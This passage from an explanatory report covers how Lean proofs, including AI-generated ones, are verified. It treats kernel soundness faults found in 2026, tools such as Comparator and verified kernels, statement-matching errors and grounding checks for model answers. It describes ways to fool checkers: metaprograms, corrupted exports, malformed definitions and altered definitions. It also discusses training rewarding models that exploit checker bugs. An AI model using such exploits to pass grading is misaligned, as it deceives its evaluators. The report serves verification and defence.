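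A Lean proof's axiom list also shows whether the proof relies on compiled code. The kernel calculates by following the logical definition of each function, which can be very slow, so Lean lets a proof run compiled code and accept the result. The proof then depends on the compiler and on every faster version of a function that a library has substituted for the logical one. In *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, the security company Trail of Bits reports finding a function for splitting text whose compiled version disagreed with its logical definition on an extreme input. That gave a contradiction, from which any statement follows, so Lean 4.33.1 put blue check marks beside a tiny "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel was not at fault, and the axiom list showed that the proof relied on compiled code. Up to Lean 4.28.0, all such proofs list an axiom called `Lean.trustCompiler`.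 In the Trail of Bits example, the list has an extra axiom specific to that theorem.

An axiom list is only as reliable as the Lean session that prints it, because metaprograms can add a theorem to Lean's records without sending it to the kernel. The third rung catches this with lean4checker, which replays the proofs stored in a build's output files through the kernel. According to The Lean Language Reference, it also catches some bugs in how Lean handles the kernel, for example when several proofs run in parallel. But lean4checker relies on the stored files being well formed, and an attacker could corrupt them. It also runs after the build, when malicious code may already have compromised the machine.

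Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* gives seven tiny Lean files to try on these checks. All seven build successfully, and five of them appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. Listing the axioms exposes two files, and replaying exposes another, which skips the kernel. Three more pass every check, including a second, independently written kernel, because they change the definitions behind the theorem. The kernel is right to accept these three because the altered statements are true, even though they don't mean what they seem to mean.

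### Comparator and SafeVerify

Comparator deals with altered definitions by requiring a copy of the statement from a trusted source. Whoever is running the check writes a challenge file, which contains the theorem with `sorry` in place of the proof. The model submits a solution file with the same theorem and a real proof. Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool's page in Lean's package registry, describes what happens next:

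1. Comparator builds the challenge file in a sandbox, which restricts what the code can write to the disk, and exports the result as plain data.
2. It does the same with the solution file.
3. It checks that the theorem in the solution has the same statement as the one in the challenge, including every definition that the statement uses.
4. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
5. It replays the exported proof through the kernel.

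The export matters because it contains no code to run. Comparator never loads the compiled files from the build, since a malformed one could compromise the checker as soon as it was in memory. The person running the check also must not build the solution on the same machine beforehand, because the build could change the challenge file, and Comparator would then compare the proof with the wrong statement.

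Trusting a pass now means assuming that Lean's logic is sound, that the kernel implements it correctly, that the sandbox and Comparator work, and that the challenge file contains the intended statement. Comparator guarantees less when a challenge leaves a definition for the solver to fill in. For example, a solver asked whether a conjecture is true or false could fill the blank with the conjecture itself and prove that it is equivalent to itself. That proof would be valid but would not settle the conjecture. According to Reservoir's page, such answers always need an additional check.

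Comparator is fairly new. In May 2025, Rute (2025) proposed an official tool of this kind on Zulip, the Lean community's forum, because the existing tools lacked official support and might rely on buggy components. One of those tools was SafeVerify. According to Reservoir's *SafeVerify*, it compares a submission with a trusted target, replays the proofs through the kernel and allows only the three standard axioms, as Comparator does. However, it works on compiled files, and by default it replays only the submission and not its imports. In a January 2026 discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2026), one participant mentioned newly discovered attacks that work on SafeVerify but not on Comparator. SafeVerify is still useful for older results because it has versions for several past releases of Lean, including one for checking DeepSeek Prover V2's published proofs. The PutnamBench leaderboard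 has also used it to verify some submissions.

Comparator can now check proofs with nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, as well as with Lean's official kernel. The earlier version of the manual, which says that Comparator uses only the official kernel, is out of date. In Lean 4.36.0, Comparator's settings file can name several kernels.

### The kernel faults of July 2026

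On 22 July, Lean 4.32.1 fixed a fault that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A malicious metaprogram could make the kernel accept a proof of `False`, a statement that is false by definition and from which any theorem follows. But according to the release note, *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* in The Lean Language Reference, the metaprogram had to run in the same process as the kernel, where code already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. Comparator was not affected.

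Three days later Ramana Kumar published a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. Under the conjecture, you can start with any positive whole number and always reach 1 by repeatedly halving the number if it is even, or tripling it and adding one if it is odd. Extensive searches have never found an exception. Kumar's Lean file contained no `sorry`, and both the official kernel and a copy of nanoda accepted it. De Moura, who created Lean and is chief architect of the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops it, recounts what followed in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it. The developers had a fix an hour later and released Lean 4.32.2 the same day.

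The fault was in how the kernel handled nested inductive types, which are data types that refer to themselves inside another type, such as a tree whose nodes each hold a list of smaller trees. The kernel converts such a definition to a simpler form and checks that form. In some cases the conversion dropped part of the original definition, so the kernel never checked that part. De Moura classes this as a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic.

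Comparator could not stop this fault by itself. The first July fault required running code, which the export does not include. This one used a malformed definition inside the proof, so the definition was exported too, and Comparator replayed it through a kernel with the same gap. The statement and the axiom list could both be correct. The release note, *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* in The Lean Language Reference, states that the fault works even with Comparator.

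Nanoda checked the part that the official kernel skipped. But the copy that accepted Kumar's file was a week old and had an unrelated fault, which its developers had since fixed. The file exploited the faults in both kernels at once. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same fault as the official one because its code for these types was translated from the official code. A second kernel made the trick harder because the file had to exploit two different faults, but it only gives that protection if it is written separately and kept up to date.

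Ordinary Lean source code could not have triggered the fault, because the part of Lean that translates source code for the kernel rejects the malformed definition. Some users therefore suggested restricting metaprogramming, which de Moura calls misguided because an attacker can bypass the translation by writing the stored files directly. The kernel therefore has to be able to reject bad input by itself.

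Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, objects to the whole approach. Lean stores each proof as a large term so that other programs can recheck it, and Paulson thinks this design also pushes so much complicated machinery into the kernel. An older design doesn't need stored proofs, because the programming language ensures that only the basic rules of inference can create a theorem. Writing two days after the Collatz fix, Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed, and saw rechecking as a constant burden for the sake of a backup that can fail too.

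The following days gave more support to the case for a second checker. Daniel Selsam at OpenAI searched the kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity and found several more mistakes, and de Moura reports that nanoda caught all of them. This second check was possible because the proof terms were stored. Paulson's point about the historical record may still stand, since the mistakes came from a deliberate search and not from proofs submitted as genuine.

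The release notes *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* in The Lean Language Reference list five definite soundness faults, including the two above. Two of the five also affected people who used Comparator with only the official kernel. *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* in The Lean Language Reference adds three more ways to prove `False`, which Selsam found with OpenAI's internal models. Nanoda caught the exploits of one and accepted the bad proof in another. The third was in the Lean runtime, the software that supports compiled Lean programs as they run. Nanoda doesn't use that runtime.

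All three of the September faults needed deliberately constructed input, so it is hard to give a proof checker a single false-pass rate. For honest attempts the rate is probably very close to zero, because very few soundness faults had been found in the years before 2026. But a writer who is searching for a fault needs only one, which will work for every theorem. Training could turn a model into such a writer, just as it taught the model in the arithmetic experiment to write "python".

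### Independent and verified kernels

One response has been to collect more kernels. The Lean Kernel Arena, a website, runs them all on the same exported proofs, some valid and some deliberately invalid. It had 36 checkers by December 2026, according to *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026). Any of them could still contain an undiscovered fault, so Breitner, who works on Lean at the FRO, argues that the real solution is a verified checker, which comes with a proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement.

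Mario Carneiro had been working towards this with lean4lean for years, but its proof did not yet cover inductive types, where the Collatz fault was. At the end of July Breitner started a less ambitious project, a checker that would justify each of its steps in a simpler logic based on set theory. It handled a good part of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, but was too slow for practical use. Some of the work led to con-leche, the first Lean kernel that is itself written in Lean and proved consistent. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision.

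De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that, according to the proof, any collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, in which every type is interpreted as a set and every theorem is true. `False` can't be true in such a model, so con-leche can't accept a proof of it, provided that the set theory is consistent. Most mathematicians already rely on a similar assumption. Hales cites a 1997 result that translates standard set theory into a type theory like Lean's, and a version of that type theory back into set theory with additional axioms.

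Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads and executes about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

Running con-leche still requires trusting other software. *Type Checking in Lean 4* lists what a user of any external checker has to trust: Lean's logic, the programmers who wrote the checker, and the compiler for the language they used. Con-leche's proof removes the need to trust the first two, if set theory is consistent, but not the compiler. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then used the tool Aeneas to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A bad proof would now have to pass both checkers, which use different compilers and runtimes that are unlikely to share the same bug.

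The guarantee is also somewhat circular, because the official Lean kernel checked the proof that con-leche is consistent. If that proof depended on a fault in the official kernel, it would guarantee nothing. This seems unlikely, given how contrived the known faults are, and other kernels can recheck the proof. Lean Kernel Arena's tests include one called con-leche, apparently an export of this project, and the Arena's *Checker "kiota"* records that kiota, a kernel written from scratch, accepts it.

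Lean 4.35.0 comes with the proof checkers nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron in addition to the official kernel, and `lake check --paranoid` runs all of them on a project. It also runs a version of the official kernel with stricter memory handling, which stops when memory becomes corrupted. As a result, some proofs that might have wrongly passed get no verdict instead.

How urgent this is depends on whether models will exploit such faults without being told to. Breitner had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless explicitly asked to, and described the apparent exceptions as publicity stunts. This is good evidence about published proofs, which Breitner follows closely, but weaker evidence about training inside AI companies, where models produce huge numbers of proofs that outsiders never see.

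*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* records a $256 bet on whether, within a year, somebody will publish an AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator, attracts expert attention, and takes at least 48 hours to expose as flawed. The flaw could be a subtly wrong statement or an exploit. Max, who works in formal methods and security, bets that this will happen, because training on Lean proofs rewards anything that the checker accepts. He also wonders whether some of the faults that OpenAI reported first turned up as cheating during training, but offers no evidence for this. Thomas, who writes Lean metaprograms professionally, also expects models to cheat but thinks that experts will notice in time, because an exported proof is inert data that they can inspect in many ways. For example, when someone writes out the malformed Collatz definition as ordinary source code, Lean immediately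 reports an error.

### When a valid proof does not pass

Proof checkers also reject valid proofs, and a rejection does not show that the statement is false, which would take a proof of its negation. If the kernel rejects a model's proof that fines never exceed $10, the program may still be correct, and the model may only have skipped a step. A grader assessing whether the model's claim is true should therefore treat a failed proof as no verdict, but one assessing the proof itself can record a fail.

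Some false fails come from the kernel's design. The kernel has to decide whether two expressions are equal by definition, but its test is incomplete, so it sometimes misses an equality that holds. The writer can usually get around this by spelling out the missing step. New kernels can also reject valid proofs because of mistakes in the kernel itself. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* reports on an experimental variant of nanoda that rejected all 49 invalid proofs but accepted only 100 of the 102 valid ones. These test cases were hand-picked, so the results don't give error rates for proofs in general.

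Most of the other cases are really no verdicts. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, has several examples from running different kernels on that proof in November 2026:

| What happened | Cause | What resolved it |
|---|---|---|
| lean4lean stopped on 5 of 175,187 modules | A default limit on the number of steps | Rerunning them with a higher limit |
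| The con-leche and con-ron versions in Lean 4.36.0 declined the proof | They did not support one of its data types | A newer version of con-leche |
| The lean4lean version in Lean 4.36.0 could not read the proof | The proof used the core library of Lean 4.33 | A build of lean4lean for Lean 4.33.1 |

In every row, the same proof passed once somebody had changed the settings or the version.

Limits can also make a verdict depend on the computer. Before Lean 4.33.0, the kernel gave up on deeply nested calculations when it ran out of one kind of memory. The amount available varied between machines, so a proof could pass on one and fail on another. The limit is now an explicit setting. Lean 4.34.0 added a 128-megabyte limit on the size of any single number the kernel computes. This stops a short malicious proof from tying up the checker, but it also blocks a legitimate proof that needs a larger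 number, unless the user raises the limit.

Changing the version of Lean can break proofs that used to pass. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports that six kernels accept all 26 Lean files behind one website's claims, but in the newest release of Lean, two of the files no longer compiled and eight theorems in the others now listed `Classical.choice` among their axioms. The article traces one of these axiom changes to Lean 4.36.0, which finds a different proof of a minor library fact that the theorem relies on. The theorem's meaning is unchanged, but a grader that allowed only the axioms on the old list would reject it. This is a good reason to allow all three standard axioms and to check each proof with the version of Lean it was written for. SafeVerify has versions for old releases for this purpose.

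External checkers have no access to Lean's compiler, so they can't check a proof that uses compiled evaluation, even if the calculation is right. Whoever sets up the grading has to decide whether such a proof fails, and should tell the model in advance if it does.

Very large proofs can also exceed the available hardware. The exported proof of the Riemann hypothesis takes up 62 gigabytes, and Sutherland recommends about 100 gigabytes of memory for checking it. Nanoda took 28 minutes on 80 threads, and con-leche took a little over three minutes on 64. The official kernel, which uses a single thread, had not finished when Sutherland published these results. De Moura notes that one Lean project already has more than 50 million lines, and that exporting and rechecking everything, the current method, won't work for projects of that size. The FRO is working on more compact exports and on ways to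 recheck only what has changed.

Some checkers report these cases separately from rejections. Con-leche uses a different exit code (the number a program returns when it finishes) for a proof it declines. The Arena also has a separate category for declined tests. Kiota, for instance, gave no wrong verdicts and declined five tests, one of them a large proof about the equations of fluid flow. But the Arena's setup for nanoda can't distinguish a rejected proof from any other failure and reports them all as rejected, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"*.

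## Whether the proved statement is the one that was asked

When Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the theorem holds as stated in Lean, but it may not answer the question that was asked. The Lean Language Reference distinguishes a valid proof from a theorem that answers the question before it describes any of its checks. Statement match means that the formal theorem and the question agree. If they don't, a valid proof is a false pass for anyone who wanted the question answered, even though the proof assistant worked correctly.

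### Valid proofs of the wrong theorem

Lean accepts this theorem about the library's fines:

```lean
theorem fine_is_seven (days : Nat) (h1 : days < 3) (h2 : days > 30) :
    min (20 * (days - 3)) 1000 = 7 := by
  omega
```

`omega` is a tactic for whole-number arithmetic. The theorem states that a book both less than 3 days late and more than 30 days late incurs a fine of 7 cents, an amount the rules never produce. No book meets both conditions, so no case can contradict the theorem, and the same proof would work for any other fine. A model could write such a theorem by mistake, for example by taking one condition from a paragraph on grace periods and the other from a paragraph on long delays.

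Changing a definition has a similar effect. Three of Sonny's test files do this and still pass every automatic check. One proves that 2 + 2 = 5 in a number system whose only number is 0, so 4 and 5 are both names for 0. Another redefines the plus sign to add one too many. The third proves that 1 is prime, using a definition that doesn't require a prime to be at least 2. The first two are obvious tricks, but a careful translator could easily make the mistake in the third.

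A translation can also be weaker than the original statement, as Mickus and Petkevičius (2026) put it in *ProofVMM*. They use a standard inequality as an example: for two numbers that are zero or more, the square root of their product is never greater than their average. If the Lean version requires both numbers to be at least 1, a proof of it doesn't cover pairs in which either number is less than 1, so it doesn't establish the inequality.

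A formal statement that is too strong is usually less dangerous than one that is too weak, because it tends to cause a failed proof rather than a false pass. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example of an overly strong statement in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. Fermat's Last Theorem is about positive whole numbers, but a two-line Lean version that looks right uses Lean's natural numbers, which include 0. That version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. It compiles, but no valid proof of it can exist. If a model writes its own statements, training that rewards finished proofs will favour weak ones.

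Some overly strong statements can still be proved in Lean, because its functions must return a value for every input. Lean's square root, for example, returns 0 for negative numbers. Suppose a theorem says that the square root of two numbers' product is at most their average, and requires only that the numbers add up to zero or more. The theorem then covers 10 and −1, whose product is −10 and whose average is 4.5. The inequality holds because Lean's square root of −10 is 0, which is less than 4.5. The theorem still covers the original question, but the extra cases have no meaning in ordinary mathematics.

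Special cases also turn up in real projects. Mickus and Petkevičius audited a campaign on faster ways to multiply large whole numbers, which has ten "missions", each aimed at one main result. The campaign's website marked five missions as proved. Three had proved the full claim, but the other two had proved it only for particular fixed constants. In a separate session, an AI model working on one of the open targets produced 21 auxiliary theorems that the kernel accepted, none of which brought the target closer to a proof.

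For programs, the formal statement is a specification, and a weak specification lets bad programs pass. A program that never charges a fine satisfies both "never more than $10" and "no fine within three days". Requiring the fine to equal the smaller of two amounts, as in the formula above, rules that program out. But this specification is nearly the program itself, and someone who misreads the rules when writing one could misread them again when writing the other.

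CLEVER, a Lean benchmark of 161 programming problems, gives some idea of how often people get specifications wrong. Each problem has an English description and a human-written formal specification. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) had three AI agents attempt the problems and report any that seemed impossible or contradictory. This turned up errors in 80 of the 161 specifications, all of which CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted. Sosso and colleagues noticed that specifications tended to restrict the program too little.

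### Buzzard's four questions

Buzzard's post proposes four questions for any collection of Lean code, particularly if an AI wrote it. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists them:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

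The first and third sound alike, but only the third can be automated. The first compares some lines of Lean with a sentence in English, which takes a person who understands both. The third compares the theorem at the end of the code with those lines, in case something in between has changed their meaning. Buzzard recommends Comparator for the third and its `--paranoid` mode for the fourth.

OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026. According to the Xena post, 290 of the results come with Lean code, but in about 38 of these (13%) the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. The main result of Paper 194, for example, is an unrestricted proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. The Lean code instead proves Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement but not the headline result.

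OpenAI said only that the code accompanied the papers, not that it proved every main theorem. Buzzard has the impression that the company published before some of the formal proofs were complete. A reader would be wrong to assume that a paper's main theorem had been proved because its Lean code compiled. A grading program that recorded "has Lean code that compiles" as "main theorem proved" would make the same error, and at most 87% of its passes would be right. Buzzard had no reason to think that the other papers would fail any of the tests, but noted that nobody had yet run the tests systematically.

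People also overstate their own formal results. When Artificial Wasteland applied the four questions to the Lean files behind its website, thirteen statements on the site turned out to be stronger than the results proved in the files.

An expert can usually answer the first question quickly, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. Buzzard mentions a Lean version of the Hodge conjecture that needs more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib, because Mathlib doesn't yet define some of the objects involved. The company Axiom has published a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's meaning depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked the definitions of the most unusual groups.

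Buzzard thinks the strongest evidence that this statement is the intended one is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is evidence against some errors. If a definition described the wrong group, the right one would be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false, so it would have no proof. But a definition so loose that many groups fit it would make the theorem easier to prove, so the proof is no evidence against that error.

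Mickus and Petkevičius point out that in a large project, a reader has to check only the final statement and the definitions it uses. The lemmas in between don't need this scrutiny, however strange they are, because the kernel has checked that the final statement follows from them.

The second question can be surprisingly hard to answer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard's computer ran out of memory, so the check gave no verdict. Buzzard told the company that no one could make any claim about the proof until the code had compiled. Anthropic then lent Buzzard a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled on it.

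### When the written proof and the Lean proof differ

A model's answer is often a written proof that a second step translates into Lean. If the translation passes Lean's check, that shows the theorem is true, but the written argument may still be wrong.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a false proof of a simple theorem, that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x$ is at least −1, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The false proof factorises the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, but the correct factorisation is $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. ChatGPT used the correct one and returned a valid Lean proof. A grader that checked only whether the Lean proof was valid would have passed the false written proof.

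Bastounis and colleagues found subtler differences between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. One lemma in the written paper bounds a function's derivatives using four additional derivatives of the input. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs five, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument.

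This does not threaten the main theorem, because Lean checked a complete chain of steps and the weaker lemma was evidently enough for that chain. But the paper's stronger lemma is supported only by its written proof. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that this proof is wrong, though they want referees to read it like any other.

They also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any computational problem, including deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. That result is about all possible texts, so it doesn't prevent a mathematician from working out what a particular theorem means, but it is a reason not to expect software to translate every text correctly.

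### What software can check about a statement

Comparing the theorem with a trusted copy, as Comparator does, catches altered definitions and missing cases. But someone has to write the trusted copy first. Mathlib contains one for the Riemann hypothesis, but not for everyday rules such as library fines. If the model that misread the question also writes the trusted copy, the comparison will pass.

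CLEVER uses a more flexible comparison. The model writes its own specification and must prove it logically equivalent to the reference, so differences in wording don't matter. Sosso and colleagues found two problems with this. One is that the check can pass when both specifications are useless, because two specifications that no program could satisfy are equivalent. This is much the same reason that the theorem about 7-cent fines is true.

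The equivalence check also rejects many reasonable specifications. In the first run, Claude wrote 161 specifications, and the agents' review found 147 valid, but only 59 passed the check. Of the other 88 valid specifications, 66 failed because the reference was faulty, and 22 failed although both versions were defensible readings of the English. Correct references reduce the problem but don't remove it. On the 80 problems with sound references, two runs produced valid specifications for 77, but the check passed only 61. If the review was right, that is a false-fail rate of about 21%. Asking Claude for several readings of each remaining problem raised the number that passed only to 65.

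Another test is to try to disprove the formal statement. Trying zeros is enough to disprove the faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. A disproof means that either the answer to the original question is no or the translation is wrong. But the test cannot detect a statement that is too weak, because such statements are usually true.

Contradictory hypotheses need a separate test, in which a prover tries to derive `False` from the hypotheses alone. This works immediately for the 7-cent fine. If the prover finds nothing before its time limit, the test is inconclusive. Finding an example that meets every hypothesis is more informative, because a single example shows that the hypotheses are consistent. It doesn't show that they are broad enough, though, since 2 and 8 meet the hypotheses of the version of the inequality that wrongly requires both numbers to be at least 1.

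A program can also check a specification by trying many inputs and looking for wrong results that the specification allows. Sosso and colleagues report that another team's tests of this sort flagged 18 of CLEVER's 161 problems, 16 of them because the specification required too little of the output. The agents' audit found errors in 80 problems, so the tests probably missed most of the flawed ones.

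The remaining option is to have a language model compare the two statements. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) describes LeanTrail, a tool that does this for whole papers. For each theorem in a paper, LeanTrail searches the Lean code for candidates with similar wording or names, and a judge model decides whether one of them matches. A separate program checks whether the proof is complete. The judge model doesn't receive that program's result, so a complete proof can't make it more likely to accept a match.

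Mickus and Petkevičius quote LeanTrail's error figures for two judge models. Of the theorems that Gemini 3.8 Flash marked as fully covered by the code, 17.9% had a Lean version weaker than the original. (This is a share of its passes, not the false-pass rate.) GPT-6 Sol never made that mistake, but it passed only 52.4% of the theorems that the code did cover, a false-fail rate of 47.6%. An evaluator could reasonably accept GPT-6 Sol's passes and send everything else to a person, which would save about half the reading.

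### The ProofGate audit

Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, in *ProofGate*, combined several of these checks to audit the published results of three AI provers on miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems that people have already written in Lean. ProofGate has four parts:

- It lists the axioms that each proof uses.
- It searches the code for banned tactics.
- It looks for counterexamples and proofs of the negation.
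- It scores how closely the Lean statement matches the English problem.

A result counts only if it passes all four. Yang and colleagues ran the axiom check on all 635 proofs that two of the systems had released, with the version of Mathlib each system had used. They found no `sorry` and no unexpected axioms. All 438 proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 also passed under a stricter rule that forbids relying on Lean's compiler, as did 186 of the 197 from Kimina-Prover. The other eleven used compiled evaluation.

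The third system, Goedel-Prover-V2, could not be checked because its released "proofs" were the benchmark's own statements with `sorry` in place of the proofs. It should get no verdict, since it may have found real proofs that its developers didn't publish.

The statements themselves did less well, with the matching score flagging 15.2% of the DeepSeek test problems as mismatched. A model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the score measures how similar the lists are. It could easily miss the difference between "at least 0" and "at least 1", which is a single character. Yang and colleagues note in its favour that the result is within 1.2 percentage points of the rate that human experts found in another study. But only the totals agree, and two graders could each reject 15% of the statements without rejecting any of the same ones.

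If the rate is about right, the weak point in these benchmark results is the translation, not the proofs. miniF2F supplies the same statements to every prover, so comparisons between provers may still be fair, but "solved 90% of the problems" would overstate what any of them had done with the original competition questions.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic, used Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and published it on 20 November 2026. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean and no written paper, so nobody could be misled by a faulty written argument, but everything depended on the formal statement. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof by answering Buzzard's four questions in turn. The checks formed a chain:

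1. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, which the release uses.
2. All 175,187 modules compiled without errors. Dozens of people repeated this and got the same exported proof.
3. The five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland also compared 8,322 Mathlib files with the official copies, byte for byte, to confirm that nobody had altered a definition there.
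4. Volunteers wrote a separate file that contains only the statement and imports only Mathlib. Comparator and con-leche's comparison mode both confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it.
5. Several kernels accepted the exported proof.

No single check would have been enough. For instance, the kernels in step 5 would also accept a valid proof about an altered zeta function, which is why steps 3 and 4 are there.

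Sutherland's page recorded 14 results at 22:05 UTC on the first day. Ten were passes of some kind, and none was a rejection. The other four show why a chain needs more than two possible results:

| Result on 20 November | Check | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts | nanoda and the newest con-leche, on the full export | Nothing further needed |
| Declined | The con-leche and con-ron versions in Lean 4.36.0 | The newest con-leche had already accepted the proof, and con-ron had by 22 November |
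| Not applicable | The lean4lean version in Lean 4.36.0 | A version built for the right release of Lean accepted every module |
| Running | Lean's official kernel and its stricter variant on the full export, and the complete Comparator run | No verdict by the morning of 22 November |

A program that recorded everything except "accepts" as a fail would have rejected a correct proof.

The accounts of the unfinished runs differ slightly. The joint statement of 21 November lists Lean's official kernel among the checkers that had accepted the export. But Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reports that the kernel's run on the full export was still going the next morning, as was the last stage of the Comparator run. The likely explanation is that the kernel had already replayed every module from the compiled files on the first day, which tests the same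 proof in a different form.

A second proof soon made those runs less important. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a rewritten version of about 76,000 lines that proves the same five statements. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran the complete Comparator check on it, with both variants of the official kernel and the four others. All six accepted it on 26 November, after five hours. Rubinstein ran the check without Comparator's sandbox because the computers didn't allow it, but Sutherland ran it inside a sandbox and got the same result.

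Only the first link depended on people. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts 24 lines that a reader has to understand, including the list of axioms, and explains what each condition is for. In Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis, if the zeta function is zero at $s$, and $s$ is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of $s$ is ½. Without the condition on even numbers, the statement would be false, because the function is zero at −2, −4 and so on.

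The condition that $s$ isn't 1 was missing from the first version. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires one, and Buzzard and another mathematician, Jordan Ellenberg, pointed out that the statement would be trivially false if Lean's made-up value were 0. The value is actually about −0.977, so the condition makes no difference, and Lean can prove that the two versions are equivalent. But it took people who knew the subject to notice that the value at 1 needed checking.

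Mathlib's statement had several years of such attention. Three of the other four theorems, which extend the hypothesis to related functions called Dirichlet L-functions, use statements that came with the release and had far fewer readers beforehand. Artificial Wasteland checked these too and found that two of them need a strict inequality, "greater than 0" instead of "at least 0", to exclude real zeros on the boundary. The release uses the strict inequality. Without it, the statements would have been false and could not have been proved, so readers most needed to look for mistakes that made the theorems too weak.

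For the main theorem, a further check helps show whether the proved statement is the one that was asked. Maier reports that volunteers combined the new proof with existing Lean code to derive Robin's inequality, a statement about sums of divisors that is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The result passed a full Comparator run. A version of the hypothesis that was too weak would probably not imply Robin's inequality, although somebody still has to read the Lean version of the inequality.

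## Comparing an answer with the supplied context

The library's model also wrote a sentence explaining the fine. A grader can compare that sentence with the rules the library supplied, although a test script can't run it and few people would prove it in Lean. The same check works for summaries, questions about a contract, and retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system looks up documents and a model answers from them. An answer is grounded if the supplied context supports every claim in it. Researchers usually call an ungrounded claim a hallucination.

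### Grounded, contradicted and unsupported

Suppose the library's page on late books reads:

> A late book costs 20 cents a day after three days' grace. The fine on one book never exceeds $10. Members under 16 have a junior card. Holders of a junior card pay no fines.

A member asks what happens when a book is late, and the model's answer has four sentences:

| Sentence in the answer | Verdict | Reason |
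|---|---|---|
| After three days' grace, the fine on a late book is 20 cents a day. | Supported | The page gives the same rule |
| It can reach $15. | Contradicted | The page sets a limit of $10 |
| You can return books at night through the slot in the front door. | Unsupported | The page doesn't mention a slot |
| A 12-year-old member pays no fine. | Supported | The two sentences about junior cards imply it together |

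The sentence about the slot is true, because the slot exists, but it is ungrounded. If the page is out of date, the sentence about 20 cents is grounded but false. Relevance and completeness are separate from both truth and grounding. The member may have no interest in the information about 12-year-olds, and an answer of "late books cost money" would be fully grounded while leaving out everything useful.

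Unsupported claims are easier to let through than contradicted ones, because nothing in the context conflicts with them. In *JuryProbe* (2026), a panel of judge models compared claims with a reference text. The panel accepted all 300 sound claims, but it also accepted 42 of 300 claims (14%) to which the researchers had added statements that the reference neither contained nor contradicted. The judges seem to have looked for conflicts with the reference instead of support from it. An earlier version of the paper reported that the panel wrongly accepted no claims, because a simulation had used the correct label in place of the judges' verdicts.

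### From an answer to a verdict

A full comparison takes five steps:

1. Split the answer into claims, each short enough to judge by itself.
2. Replace pronouns with what they refer to. "It can reach $15" becomes "The fine on a late book can reach $15".
3. Find the sentences in the context that bear on each claim.
4. Decide whether those sentences support the claim, contradict it or do neither.
5. Combine the verdicts on the claims into a verdict or a score for the answer.

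A mistake at any step can make the result wrong. If the program takes "it" to mean the daily charge, it checks a claim the model never made. If the search misses the sentence about who has a junior card, the claim about the 12-year-old looks unsupported.

The judge prompt in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) gives several rules for deciding whether a passage supports a claim. The passage must establish the whole claim, and partial support gets a separate label. A compound claim is refuted if any part of it is contradicted. A passage about something else with the same name, such as a planet when the claim is about a chemical element, is irrelevant. A figure for one year doesn't by itself refute a claim about another, and a missing step makes a claim unknown, not false.

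The usual score for a whole answer is the share of its claims that the context supports. With $S$ supported claims, $C$ contradicted and $U$ unsupported, and leaving out greetings, opinions and anything else that needs no support, the share is

$$G = \frac{S}{S + C + U}$$

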